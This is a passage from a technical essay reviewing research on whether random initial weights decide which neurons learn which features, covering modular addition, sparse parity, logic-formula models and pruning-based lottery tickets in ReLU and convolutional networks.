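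They prove that a surely lucky neuron's component along its feature grows faster than its other components until it dominates, and that it stays dominant for the rest of training. Every feature has at least one such neuron and at most d^0.01 potentially lucky ones. The feature becomes dominant while the network's accuracy is still near 50%, before the network is useful. In this model, random initialisation alone determines the small set of features that each neuron learns.

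The trained neurons look almost nothing like their starting weights. If a neuron starts with a cosine of 0.15 to a feature and ends up pointing along it, its final weights also have a cosine of about 0.15 with its starting weights. Weak similarity between a filter before and after training is therefore not evidence against the idea that initial overlap decides which filter wins.

This is the strongest theoretical support for the mechanism, but several features of the set-up favour it. The outgoing weights are fixed at 1. Each neuron responds only when its input passes a threshold, which the training procedure raises by a fixed amount at every step. As the threshold rises, a neuron with a slightly larger component along a feature still responds when that feature is present, while neurons with smaller components stop responding and lose their training signal, so a tiny initial difference can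 become decisive. Allen-Zhu and Li defend the schedule by pointing out that neurons in an image classifier also become active on fewer inputs as training proceeds, and they say the proof extends to trained biases for some kinds of noise.

The result also concerns very large d. At d = 576, a width of d^1.01 is about 614 neurons, and a calculation from the normal distribution shows that only about a fifth of the features would have a neuron above the upper threshold. An average of one such neuron per feature would require roughly 3,000 neurons. The theorem therefore shows that small leads can decide the outcome, but not that they do so in layers of ordinary size.

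### Leads that change during training

A filter's initial lead in overlap with a useful feature decides whether it wins only if the competition stays the same during training, and there is good evidence that it often doesn't. In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) derived equations for the overlap of every student filter with every teacher filter during training. They proved that these equations become exact as the input dimension becomes very large, if the filters have a smooth, bounded response. When only the first layer trains, such a network usually goes through a long plateau during which every student filter has about the same overlap with every teacher filter. Each student filter specialises in one teacher filter only after this plateau, and the error then drops sharply.

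On the plateau, all the filters have picked up the average of the teacher's features, because doing so reduces the error fastest. The filters are now nearly alike, so only the small differences left between them can decide which one wins. Those differences may come from the starting overlaps, but they may also come from other parts of the starting weights or the order of the examples.

A filter can also change its target during training. Tian (2020), in *Student Specialization in Deep Rectified Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension*, gave teacher filters outgoing weights of different sizes. Student filters quickly matched the teacher filters with large outgoing weights, which affect the output most, but took far longer to match the weak ones. An earlier draft of the paper shows runs with five teacher filters in which several student filters first moved towards the strongest. In one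 run, the student filter that eventually matched the weakest teacher filter had first moved towards the strongest and turned away later, so its initial overlap with the weak feature can't be the whole reason it won. From such runs, Tian concluded that lucky weights probably can't be identified until the filters have begun to separate.

Tian's main theorem shows that once the gradient is small enough on every training example, each teacher filter has at least one close match among the student filters of the lowest layer, subject to conditions on the data and on which filters are active together. The theorem does not involve the starting weights. For one hidden layer and a gradient of exactly zero, a second theorem shows that unmatched student filters contribute nothing to the output, provided that enough other filters are active where the unmatched ones switch on. The teacher therefore determines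 which features the student must contain, which fits the view that chance only determines which student filters learn them. But the main theorem applies only once training has reached a small enough gradient, and does not guarantee that it will. In the experiments, students with exactly as many filters as the teacher had enough capacity to match it perfectly but still got stuck.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin and colleagues, 2025) offers a more detailed picture of how the competition changes, for networks with one hidden layer and extremely small starting weights. It divides neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are still near zero, and active ones, which shape the output. Training alternates between two phases:

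1. The active neurons stay in balance while each dormant neuron turns towards the direction most correlated with the remaining error. Dormant neurons barely affect the output, so they do this independently of each other.
2. One dormant neuron becomes large enough to matter and grows rapidly. The active neurons adjust, the loss drops, and the remaining error changes.

The first dormant neuron to activate therefore determines which feature the network learns next, and when. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) uses the same framework to explain loss curves that fall in steps, with a plateau during each period of competition.

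In this account, a neuron's initial lead matters most in the first round. After that, the remaining neurons compete to reduce a different error, starting from the directions they reached in the previous round. A neuron's initial overlap with the third feature could therefore be a poor guide to its overlap when the network starts learning that feature. The framework also depends on tiny starting weights. With weights of ordinary size, many neurons affect the output from the first step, and the rounds can overlap in time.

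### When several filters share a feature

All of this assumes that each feature has one winner. Tian and colleagues note that two student filters may both start near a teacher filter and move towards it until together they account for it. Their theorem excludes this case by assuming that the surplus filters start far from every teacher filter.

Zhu, Liu and Cevher (2025), in *How Gradient Descent Balances Features*, prove that several filters normally share a feature in one setting. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU filters with outgoing weights fixed at 1, and the teacher filters are perpendicular and equally long. Each student filter turns towards the teacher filter it was nearest to at the start, then grows alongside the other student filters that turned towards the same one. If eight student filters share a teacher filter, each ends up with between 1/32 and 1/2 of the teacher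 filter's length. The initial overlap therefore decides which feature a filter learns, but no single filter wins out over the others learning that feature.

This result also assumes a better start than random initialisation provides. Each student filter must have a substantial overlap with exactly one teacher filter and almost none with the others. With four teacher filters and a target accuracy of 0.1 for the first phase, the angles to the other three may differ from 90 degrees by at most 0.00025 radians. For random filters with 576 weights, the typical deviation is 0.042 radians, more than 150 times that limit. Zhu and colleagues assume this separation already exists when their analysis begins, so they leave out the earlier stage, in which a small random lead would have to grow into that separation.

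Whether one filter wins a useful feature or several share it can also depend on which weights are trained. Goldt and colleagues trained student networks with smooth, S-shaped responses. When they trained only the first layer, each teacher filter ended up with one matching student filter, and the surplus student filters mostly picked up noise. When they trained both layers, two of the five student filters matched one teacher filter and the other three matched the second. The outgoing weights in each group added up to roughly the outgoing weight of the teacher filter it matched, so the group's output was a weighted average of several estimates. This averaging reduced the effect of noise, and larger students did better.

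Goldt and colleagues saw no clean specialisation with ReLU filters. The student's filters overlapped partly with the teacher's, and their sum reproduced the teacher's output. Tian's theorem does not apply here because it requires the gradient to almost vanish on every example. The random noise in these experiments' training outputs prevents that.

Sharing is therefore most likely when growth is close to proportional, when the starting weights are large, or when one strong feature attracts many filters before weaker features begin to affect training. In these cases there may be no clear winner, and a ranking based on removing one filter at a time could place all eight filters that share a feature below a single filter that holds a weaker one.

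### What would settle the question in real networks

In an ordinary network, nobody knows the useful features before training. Using a filter's trained direction as the feature and measuring how close the filter started to it is circular, because trained weights are the starting weights plus whatever training added. If training adds a vector perpendicular to the starting weights and equally long, the filter's weights before and after training have a cosine similarity of 0.71, even if the starting direction had no influence on what the filter learned. A fair test would take the feature's direction from networks trained with other seeds, then check whether the filters that start closest to it are the ones that learn it. For small networks trained on modular addition, parity or logic formulas, researchers can often write down the features without training anything.

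A correlation would still leave the cause open, since a filter with a high overlap may differ from its rivals in other ways. Researchers could test whether overlap is the cause by taking the two filters with the highest starting overlaps, say 0.12 and 0.10, and exchanging only their components along the feature. If overlap decides the winner, the filters should switch roles. Exchanging the whole filters would not test this, because symmetry guarantees that their roles would switch. Exchanging the components moves each filter by only 0.02 of its length, so the experiment needs a control in which both filters move equally far in random directions. If these random moves change the winner just as often, the outcome is sensitive to the starting weights in general and overlap has no special role.

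Researchers could also measure how large a lead a filter needs by raising its initial overlap in small steps until it wins nine times out of ten. In a layer of 64 filters with 576 weights each, the differences that occur by chance would often be enough if the required lead were 0.01. If it were 0.2, initial overlap could still affect which filter wins, but random initialisation would rarely produce a large enough lead to decide the outcome.

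In deeper layers, a filter's input changes during training. A fifth-layer filter, for example, takes its input from fourth-layer filters, which start out random. The direction that will later represent "wheel" in that input may not represent anything yet, so the filter's overlap with it before training has no clear meaning. This would explain why an order computed from the starting weights of two networks did not help to align them after training. The overlap mechanism is most likely to hold in the first layer, where the input is fixed and the filters have few weights. For deeper layers, a better test would measure overlap at several points early in training to find when it starts to predict which filter wins.

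## Can the winner be predicted before training?

For some simple tasks, researchers can write down the useful features in advance. They can then score a network's starting weights against those features, train the network, and check whether the highest-scoring candidate won. Versions of this test on modular addition, sparse parity and logic formulas have given rather different results.

### Modular addition

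Modular addition wraps round like a clock. For example, 15 + 12 gives 4 with a modulus of 23, because 27 is 4 more than 23. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons on all 529 pairs of numbers from 0 to 22. Each neuron has 23 incoming weights, one for each possible input, and 23 outgoing weights, one for each possible answer. Given x and y, the neuron adds the incoming weights for those two numbers and applies the ReLU. It then multiplies the result by each outgoing weight, which raises or lowers the score of the corresponding answer.

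Any list of 23 numbers is the sum of a constant and 11 waves, which complete 1, 2, ..., 11 cycles over the length of the list. The number of cycles is the wave's frequency. Each wave also has a magnitude (its height) and a phase (how far it is shifted, given as an angle). A neuron's random incoming and outgoing weights are therefore each a mixture of all 11 frequencies. After training, each neuron has one frequency that dominates both its incoming and outgoing weights.

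The incoming and outgoing waves also need compatible phases. If the incoming wave has phase φ, the neuron adds cos(ωx + φ) and cos(ωy + φ), where ω is 2π/23 times the frequency. Squaring this sum produces, among other terms, a wave that depends on x + y and has phase 2φ. The ReLU has a similar effect. The neuron's output favours the right answer only if ψ, the phase of the outgoing wave, matches 2φ. Phase misalignment is the shortest angle between ψ and 2φ, from 0 to 180 degrees. For example, if φ is 50 degrees and ψ is 80, the misalignment is 20 degrees.

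For small starting weights and a neuron that squares its input, He and colleagues derived how each frequency changes. Let α be its incoming magnitude, β its outgoing magnitude, D its misalignment and p the modulus:

- dα/dt = 2p · α · β · cos D
- dβ/dt = p · α² · cos D
- dD/dt = −p · (4β + α²/β) · sin D

A well-aligned frequency grows quickly. One misaligned by more than 90 degrees shrinks at first, because the cosine of its misalignment is negative. Misalignment always moves towards zero, and moves faster when the magnitudes are large. None of the three equations contains another frequency or another neuron, so while the weights are small, each of the 11 frequencies in a neuron changes independently of the others.

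Suppose two frequencies start with equal magnitudes, one misaligned by 20 degrees and the other by 70. Solving the equations gives these outgoing magnitudes, as multiples of the starting value:

| Frequency that starts 20° out | Frequency that starts 70° out | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 6.5 | 7.7 |

The 70-degree frequency soon lines up too, but by then it is behind. Because a frequency's growth rate rises more than proportionally with its size, small leads become large ones.

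Corollary 6.1 of the paper predicts that, with high probability, the frequency with the smallest starting misalignment will dominate the neuron. It assumes that the neurons square their inputs, that all frequencies in a neuron start with the same small magnitude κ in both layers, that their phases are random, and that the weights follow the gradient continuously on the full dataset. For any chosen ε between 0 and 1, the other frequencies fall below ε times the winner's outgoing magnitude within a time of order log p / (pκ). The phrase "with high probability" excludes cases where the two smallest misalignments are nearly equal. With 11 random misalignments, the smallest averages 15 degrees and the next smallest 30, so the gap is usually large enough.

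An ordinary random start also gives the frequencies different magnitudes. He et al. varied both starting magnitude and misalignment, and found that frequencies with larger starting magnitudes and smaller misalignments were larger after 10,000 steps. A prediction needs both numbers because a frequency with a larger starting magnitude can beat a better-aligned one. ReLU neurons make prediction slightly harder because a neuron's main frequency leaks weakly into its multiples, roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the multiple.

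One frequency can also win in each neuron long before the network works on unseen pairs. He and colleagues held back a quarter of the pairs from training and added weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights. The network first memorised its training pairs and failed on pairs it had not seen in either order. By the end of that stage, a single frequency already stood out in each neuron, with some noise that weight decay later removed.

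### What luck decides in modular addition

This competition takes place within each neuron. The network as a whole ends up with all 11 frequencies, almost regardless of the seed. If each neuron is equally likely to learn any of the frequencies, independently of the others, the chance that none of 512 neurons learns a particular one is (10/11)⁵¹², or less than one in 10²¹. With only 20 neurons, the network would miss between one and two frequencies on average. In a wide layer, then, random initialisation determines which neurons learn each frequency, but not what the network computes.

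The network benefits from having all the frequencies. A single neuron's output is noisy, but the noise cancels when the outputs of neurons with different frequencies and phases are combined. He and colleagues built networks of 128 neurons by hand and limited the number of frequencies. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11.

It is also hard to say that any neuron won in the ReLU network, because the trained neurons had nearly equal magnitudes. He and colleagues also tried squaring neurons, which are the easiest to analyse but work less well in practice. A few with well-aligned phases outgrew the rest and dominated the output, and training became unstable.

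Chance has so much influence here because, with a prime modulus, the task doesn't favour any frequency: relabelling the numbers can turn any frequency into any other. This symmetry fails for a modulus such as 66. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) trained 500 seeds per architecture and found that fully connected networks that learned frequency 22 or 33 used far fewer neurons for it than for other frequencies.

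Chance matters more when the frequencies must share trainable parameters. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) also studied modular addition in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, but their network first converts each number into an embedding, a trainable list of 128 values that all the neurons use. With strong weight decay, only three to five frequencies remained in the embedding. The seed affects which features the network uses, even though the finished networks solve the same task.

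Ding and colleagues fixed an embedding's starting values and redrew everything else 50 times, then repeated this for ten embeddings. Frequencies that were stronger in the starting embedding survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85. But strong frequencies did not always survive, so the other weights and the choice of training data matter too.

They also trained a simple classifier to predict which frequencies survive, using each frequency's starting strength and its rate of change at step 4. It was right 83.8% of the time. But with a modulus of 59, which they used in at least some experiments, there are 29 frequencies, and always guessing that a frequency won't survive would be right 83% to 90% of the time, so the classifier adds little unless they balanced the two groups.

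Their intervention is more convincing. They changed the starting strength of one frequency and left the others alone. It survived almost every time if it started much stronger than the rest, and rarely if it started much weaker. This is close to the causal test that overlap in ordinary networks still lacks. In one puzzling result, they started two frequencies strong and all the others near zero. The strongest always survived, but training sometimes revived some of the near-zero frequencies.

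The number of frequencies that survive training depends on more than the seed. Ding and colleagues found that more survive with larger embeddings. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) varied the learning rule, using a modulus of 31. It compared backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, with an alternative called DFC. To keep 95% of their accuracy, networks trained with backpropagation needed 6.7 input frequencies on average, while those trained with DFC needed 9.3.

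### Sparse parity

Suppose a room has a light and n switches. Flipping any one of k switches changes the light, and the others do nothing. The task is to work out which k switches matter from examples of switch positions and the resulting light. This is hard because someone who knows only k − 1 of the relevant switches can predict the light no better than chance.

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, describe success on this task as a trade between data, width, time and luck. They first prove a limit. Take a network with r weights, trained for T steps with gradients accurate to within τ, which requires roughly 1/τ² examples. If

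rT / (τ²δ) ≤ ½ × (number of possible sets of k switches),

then for some set of switches, the training steps carry no information about the right answer with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof allows worst-case errors in the gradient up to τ. With 100 switches, of which 4 matter, there are about 3.9 million possible sets. A 10% chance of success then requires rT/τ² to exceed about 196,000, and a 50% chance requires five times as much. More weights, more steps or more data can all pay the bill, or one can accept worse odds.

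Their positive result says how a network can pay with width. Each neuron starts with s randomly chosen incoming weights set to 1 and the rest at zero, and training can then change all of them. In the informal version of the theorem, the network identifies the relevant switches with probability 0.99, in a number of steps that does not grow with n, in either of two regimes:

- If s is sufficiently larger than k, the width should be proportional to (n/s)^k and the number of examples to n²(s/k)^(k−1).
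- If s is smaller than k, the width should be proportional to (n/k)^s and the number of examples to (n/k)^(k−s−1).

In the case with larger s, a neuron is lucky if its s starting connections happen to include all k relevant switches. A lucky neuron still has to find out which of its connections matter, but it has fewer candidates to sort through and so needs fewer examples. Here is how the trade works for 100 switches with 4 relevant ones:

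| Starting connections per neuron | Chance that a neuron is lucky | Width for a 99% chance of at least one | Relative amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 6.4% | 70 | 100 |
| 11 | 0.0084% | about 55,000 | 1 |

The sparser start needs nearly 800 times as many neurons but only about a hundredth of the data. The full theorem needs several lucky neurons with suitable biases, so real widths would be larger. Width acts as a parallel search because each neuron is a separate guess about where to look.

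The proof is weaker when s is less than k. It shows that some subnetwork approximately computes the answer after one training step, but not that further training makes the whole network do so.

Edelman and colleagues then ran about 200,000 training runs with 50 to 300 switches, 3 or 4 relevant ones, widths from 10 to 100,000 and up to a million examples. They repeated each setting 50 times and counted a run as successful if its test error fell to 10% or less within 100,000 steps. Wider networks succeeded more often in every setting, apart from differences small enough to be noise. This held for the usual dense random start and for neurons that started with two connections each. More data helped less reliably, and in some settings the success rate fell as the dataset grew, then recovered.

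These runs show that more guesses help, but not that the trained network relies on the lucky neurons. Edelman and colleagues tested this in a smaller experiment that selected whole neurons instead of single weights. They trained a network of 100 neurons, each starting with two connections, on 50 switches, of which 5 were relevant. They then kept the five neurons with the largest trained weights, reset them to their starting values and retrained them with different data orders. The error started high but dropped quickly, which did not happen with most groups of five neurons given new random weights.

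In a network like this, about 19 of the 100 neurons start with at least one relevant switch, but on average fewer than one starts with two, so most of those five probably had a partial head start at best. Even a partial head start is useful information before training, but only to someone who already knows which switches matter.

### Logic formulas

In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit trained small networks on formulas such as "A and B and C and D, or E and F and G and H". A formula is true if at least one of its clauses is true, and each clause needs four particular inputs to be on. The network mixes the inputs before they reach its hidden layer, but the mixing is known, so one can undo it and read off each neuron's weights on the original inputs.

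This gives four numbers for each neuron and clause. If a neuron raises the output, all four tend to end up positive, so the neuron responds when the whole clause is true. If it lowers the output, one tends to end up positive and three negative. These sign patterns are the codes from the earlier discussion of tickets, and a near-code has one sign wrong. Near-codes are common in random weights, because 5 of the 16 ways to choose four signs have at most one minus. There are far too many candidates for closeness to a code to be enough to win.

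In one run, Bebchuk and Shavit kept the 25% of hidden-layer weights that were largest after training and measured accuracy at each stage:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full network, trained | 0.978 |
| Mask applied to the trained weights | 0.725 |
| Mask applied to the untrained weights | 0.856 |
| Subnetwork retrained from the untrained weights | 0.963 |

The mask works better on the untrained weights than on the trained ones it came from. Each of the four numbers for a clause is a sum over many weights, so deleting three quarters of the weights changes all the sums. This destroyed codes in the trained network that relied on the deleted weights. It also happened to create many new codes in the untrained network, a small-scale version of the supermask effect, and retraining then added more.

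Many candidates that start close to a code still lose, mostly on crowded neurons, where several clauses have near-codes at once. For example, suppose one neuron serves two clauses, A to D and E to H, with weights of 1 on all eight inputs and a bias of −3. It correctly outputs 1 when A to D are on, but it also outputs 1 when only A, B, E and F are on, although neither clause is true. In the run above, one neuron was on course to carry four codes, and retraining moved one of them to a different neuron.

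Each clause needs a code, but any neuron with room can hold it, so the same feature often returns on a different neuron. In experiments with 32 neurons and half the weights kept, retrained tickets recovered 53% of the full network's codes on the same neuron, compared with 20% for random masks. The share was consistently higher when Bebchuk and Shavit counted codes that returned on any neuron. They therefore describe a ticket as preserving a family of features rather than a list of neurons. Some of the final codes also came from positions that had not looked promising early on, and some features formed an exact code only after competing candidates had disappeared from other neurons.

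Bebchuk and Shavit also tried using closeness for prediction. They ranked each combination of neuron and clause by its distance from a code, or by how it moved towards one early in training, and built masks from the best candidates. They compared these with masks based on weight size or gradients, at several points from before training to epoch 20. The rules based on codes did better in most comparisons. They were only slightly more accurate than weight size but recovered substantially more exact codes.

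Restarting the ticket from epoch 10 instead of from its original weights raised the share of eventual code positions that began with at least a near-code from 69% to 79%, and more than a third were already exact. The first ten epochs of training had therefore determined some of the outcome that the original weights had not. Width also mattered. With 128 to 256 neurons, every selection rule compared gave nearly perfect accuracy, because there were enough good candidates that it hardly mattered which ones a rule chose.

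### How far the predictions reach

The three tasks allow different predictions. In He and colleagues' network, one can predict which feature a given neuron will learn. In sparse parity, one can predict which neurons will find a given feature with the least data. For logic formulas, one can predict which features will return, but only roughly where.

I think the main reason for the difference is how much the candidates have to share.

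The frequencies in He and colleagues' neurons barely affect each other while the weights are small, so each candidate's own starting values are enough to predict whether it wins. Ding and colleagues' frequencies share an embedding, and the clauses in a formula share neurons, so the outcome for each candidate also depends on its competitors, and its own score is less predictive. Filters in an image classifier share a great deal, which suggests that the winners will be harder to predict.

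All of these predictions also require a list of the useful features, which nobody has for photographs. Bebchuk and Shavit acknowledge the gap between the models they studied and larger ones, and compare their result to a cancer cure that works in mice.

Edelman and colleagues also went beyond toy tasks, testing networks on 16 tables of data covering subjects such as credit, house prices and particle physics. Wide networks generally did better than narrow ones, even with little data, and starting each neuron with only a few connections sometimes helped too. Their best networks had a lower median error than random forests, a strong standard method for tables, on 7 of the 16 datasets when trained on all the data, but on only 2 when trained on 1% of it. They call these experiments preliminary. The results fit parallel search, but nobody identified a lucky neuron in these networks, and width can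 help for other reasons.

### A test on a convolutional network

A test on real filters would have to measure more than overlap. In *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, Wang (2026) gave eight neurons the same starting direction and the same contribution to the output, and varied only the balance between incoming and outgoing weights. When the balance was the same for all eight, they learned the feature and shared it equally. Wang then gave one neuron an outgoing weight of about 5.7 and incoming weights of length 0.02, and swapped these values for the other seven. That one neuron learned the feature alone and the contributions of the others vanished, although the trained network computed the same function.

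A short weight vector with a large outgoing weight turns quickly, so it reaches the feature first and removes the error that would have turned the others. An ordinary random start does not contain imbalances of 250 to 1, so the effect should be much smaller there. Still, a score based on direction alone could miss part of what the starting weights determine.

The best place to start is the first layer of an image classifier, where the input is fixed. With 64 filters in that layer, the test could go like this:

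1. Train 20 networks from different seeds, match their first-layer filters, and keep 20 features that appear in nearly all of them.
2. Use these networks to fit a score for how likely a filter is to learn each feature, based only on starting weights. Include its overlap with the feature, the sizes of its incoming and outgoing weights, and its overlap with competing features.
3. Draw 50 new seeds and record the predicted winner for every feature before training.
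4. Train the new networks and count the correct predictions.

This gives 1,000 predictions, of which random guessing would get about 16 right. Getting several hundred right would show that the starting weights largely decide which filter learns what in that layer. If the score did little better than guessing before training but much better after the first 1% of training, the outcome would be settled early, but this score could not predict it from the starting weights. Repeating some runs with the same starting weights but the data in a different order would show how much any score could predict from those weights.

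As with the frequencies in the embedding, researchers should then raise the score of a filter that would otherwise lose and check whether it learns the feature instead. They could also look at features that appear with only some seeds. If such a feature tends to be missing when no filter started with a high score for it, then the random starting weights affect what the network learns, not just which filter learns it.

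## Can whole filters be selected from a random network, or only single weights?

The claim about starting weights concerns filters, but most of the lottery ticket evidence comes from masks on single weights. Such a mask both selects filters and changes the ones it keeps. For example, if a filter starts at (0.5, −0.4, 0.3) and the mask removes its second weight, the filter becomes (0.5, 0, 0.3), which points 34 degrees away from its original direction. Removing whole filters instead leaves the remaining filters at their random initial values.

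For filters with many weights, deleting single weights gives a much closer match to a feature than selecting whole filters. Take a filter with 576 normally distributed weights, and a feature whose 576 entries are all the same size but have mixed signs. About half the filter's weights have the same sign as the corresponding entry of the feature. Deleting the other half raises the cosine between filter and feature from around 0 to about 0.56 for almost any random filter. Without deleting weights, even the best of 10³¹ random filters would on average have a cosine below 0.5.

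### The random features model

If the filters have to keep their random weights, training can still adjust how much each one counts. The random features model, f(x) = Σ uⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x), does this by training only the output weights uⱼ and leaving the filters wⱼ fixed. It is easy to fit because its output is a weighted sum of fixed responses.

Malach and colleagues proved that, with one hidden layer, selecting whole filters is about as powerful as training the output weights of random filters, even though the selected filters keep their random output weights. Training can match any selection, because removing a filter is the same as setting its output weight to zero. Conversely, suppose that n random filters can reach a low loss with trained output weights of limited size. A much wider random network then very probably contains a set of whole filters that reaches the same loss, once we multiply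 its output by a constant. The width needed grows only polynomially with n and with the precision required. The proof treats the wide network as many small ones side by side, and keeps or removes each filter according to its random output weight.

Because of this equivalence, selecting whole filters has the same limits as using random features. Yehudai and Shamir showed in 2019 that random features cannot approximate some single ReLU neurons unless the number of filters or the size of the output weights grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Malach and colleagues concluded that removing single weights is strictly more powerful than removing neurons. However, the hard neurons in Yehudai and Shamir's proof can have very large biases, up to the order of d⁴ for d inputs, so the difficulty might have come from the bias.

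### Copying one ReLU neuron

Ferré, Giroire and colleagues (2026), in *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning*, removed the biases and found that selecting whole filters still requires a large number of random filters. Their target is a single neuron, max(0, w·x), with d inputs and a weight vector of length √d. They ask how many random filters a network with one hidden layer needs for some subset of them to match the target to within ε on all inputs up to a fixed length.

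If the output weights all have a fixed size, the network needs at least on the order of d/ε filters, as long as that number is not already exponential in d. If the output weights are normally distributed too, the proven minimum is lower, on the order of √d · log(d)/ε. When masks can remove single weights, about d · log(d/ε) hidden units are enough, by the subset-sum result of Pensia and colleagues. For 100 inputs, ignoring constants, the numbers are:

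| Allowed error | Whole filters, fixed-size output weights (minimum) | Whole filters, random output weights (minimum) | Single weights (enough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 4,600 | 920 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 460,000 | 1,380 |
| 0.000001 | 100,000,000 | 46,000,000 | 1,840 |

Making the error 100 times smaller therefore takes 100 times as many whole filters, but only about 460 more hidden units if we can remove single weights. At an error of 0.01, the unknown constants could matter as much as the gap between the two methods. The gap matters more in deep networks, where errors build up from layer to layer, so each layer has to be very precise.

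The proof uses the kinks in the network's output. Suppose all the inputs are zero except two, the first equal to t and the second fixed at 1. A filter with weights a and b on these inputs outputs max(0, at + b), which has a kink at t = −b/a. If the target's weights are all 1, its kink is at t = −1. A random filter with weights 0.8 and −0.4 has its kink at t = 0.5, where the target is straight. We can keep this filter only if another one cancels its kink, such as a filter with weights 0.79 and −0.40 and an output weight of the opposite sign.

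Ferré and colleagues divide the line into on the order of 1/ε intervals, each of length ε. Adding a filter usually puts a kink in a straight interval and rarely straightens a bent one, so the chance that k given filters leave no stray kinks shrinks exponentially with k, until k is on the order of 1/ε. The same filters must pass this test on d/2 separate pairs of inputs. For large sets of filters, the chance of passing all the tests is at most about e^(−cd/ε), where c is a constant. A network with N filters has only 2^N subsets, so N must be at least on the order of d/ε for success to be likely.

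This proof does not work for normally distributed output weights, because a stray kink adds little error if its output weight is close to zero. Ferré and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition, that some filter must have a kink close to the target's along each of d − 1 lines. The position of a kink does not depend on the output weights, so the second bound also applies to the random features model, where those weights are trained.

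If all the output weights equal 1, the number of filters needed is exponential in d, which is much larger than d/ε. Kinks can't cancel in that case, and the target outputs zero on half of all inputs, so every filter we keep must output almost nothing there. This is possible only if the filter points almost exactly in the target's direction, which few random filters do. The d/ε bound is more informative for output weights of +1 and −1, which the same proof covers.

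The comparison with single weights is inexact because the networks differ at the output. In the constructions that remove single weights, the output unit applies its own ReLU, which supplies the target's kink. The network in Ferré and colleagues' theorems only adds up its filters' outputs. I expect the gap would remain if an output ReLU were added, because stray kinks would still have to cancel wherever the output is positive, but the theorems don't cover that case.

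Selecting whole filters may also require more random filters than these bounds suggest. Ferré and colleagues conjecture that the number needed grows exponentially with d, and that no strategy does much better than keeping the single best filter, for which they prove exponential growth. With a target of length 1 and an allowed error of 0.01, the one filter kept would have to point within 0.6 degrees of the target.

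### Structured tickets in convolutional networks

However, a theorem about convolutional networks seems to show that whole filters can be selected. In *Polynomially Overparameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets*, da Cunha, d'Amore and Natale (2023) prove that removing whole filters and regular blocks of weights from a large enough random network can produce a good approximation of any smaller convolutional network of a given shape. The size required grows polynomially with the size of the target's layers, and only with the square of log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed error.

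Removing the blocks makes the difference. The random network has two layers for each layer of the target. The first is a 1 × 1 layer, whose filters look at one position in the image and mix the channels there. (A channel is the map of responses from one filter in the previous layer.) The mask then works in two steps:

1. It removes blocks of weights so that each 1 × 1 filter keeps only one input channel. With 64 channels, a filter loses 63 of its 64 weights.
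2. It removes some of the 1 × 1 filters completely, along with the weights in the next layer that took input from them.

The first step changes the surviving filters so that each one multiplies a single channel by a number and applies the ReLU. Its only kink is where that channel crosses zero, so the stray kinks of the previous proof can't occur. In the second step, each remaining 1 × 1 filter passes its channel on to random spatial weights in the next layer, which adds up the results. Choosing which filters to keep therefore means choosing which sets of random weights to add together. This is the subset-sum method again, but a single choice of filters now has to get many numbers right at once.

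For a target layer with 16 filters of 3 × 3 pixels, each choice has to match 144 numbers. The theorem then requires on the order of 144⁵, or about 62 billion, 1 × 1 filters per input channel, ignoring constants and logarithms. Its first version gave 80 trillion. da Cunha and colleagues suspect that the subset-sum part of the problem needs far fewer random vectors than they can prove. Even a much better bound would still apply to filters that a mask has already altered, so it would not contradict the results on whole neurons.

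### Selecting whole units in practice

In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) tested the selection of whole units directly. They froze the weights of a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units and trained only a mask that switched units on or off. On MNIST, the mask kept 4,527 units on average, and the network classified 91.9% of the test digits correctly. Zhou and colleagues' masks on single weights had reached 95.3% in a network with only 400 hidden units, but that network had an extra layer, and its mask could switch 266,200 weights on or off, compared with 10,000 units here.

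When Williams and colleagues trained the biases instead of a mask, accuracy rose to 93.4%. A very negative bias switches a unit off, but a smaller change shifts the point at which it starts to respond, so training biases does slightly more than select units. They then trained separate biases for seven image tasks, including handwritten digits, Japanese characters and clothing, using the same 32,000 frozen units. On most tasks, accuracy was close to that of a fully trained network. Some groups of units responded strongly to only one task, although a strong response does not prove that a unit is useful.

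When the weights are frozen, the random draw largely decides which filters matter for a given task. Williams and colleagues trained a mask twice on the same frozen weights, and both runs kept mostly the same units. But a unit that starts out useless stays useless here, because its weights can't change as they can in ordinary training.

### Random filters with trained combinations

Random filters work much better if training can combine them freely. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, froze the spatial filters of standard image classifiers at their random starting values and trained everything else. On CIFAR-10, networks with a 1 × 1 layer after each spatial layer lost 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points of accuracy, while the others lost at least 16. On ImageNet, networks with such layers lost 3 to 8 points, and ResNet-18, which lacks them, lost 35.

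A 1 × 1 layer computes weighted sums of the responses from the layer before. If nothing comes between the two layers, a weighted sum of the responses is the same as the response of a weighted sum of the filters. A 3 × 3 array contains nine numbers, so weighted sums of nine random arrays can almost always produce any 3 × 3 array. Selecting a single random array gives a much poorer match, even at this small size. The best of 64 typically has a cosine of 0.71 with a given pattern, which is an angle of 45 degrees.

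To test this explanation, Gavrikov and Keuper inserted a 1 × 1 layer directly after every spatial layer of a ResNet-18 variant and increased the number of spatial filters feeding into it. They trained each version once on ImageNet:

| Spatial filters per original filter | Accuracy, random filters frozen | Accuracy, all filters trained |
|---|---|---|
| No 1 × 1 layer added | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| 1 | 61.3% | 71.8% |
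| 8 | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| 64 | 72.5% | 71.9% |

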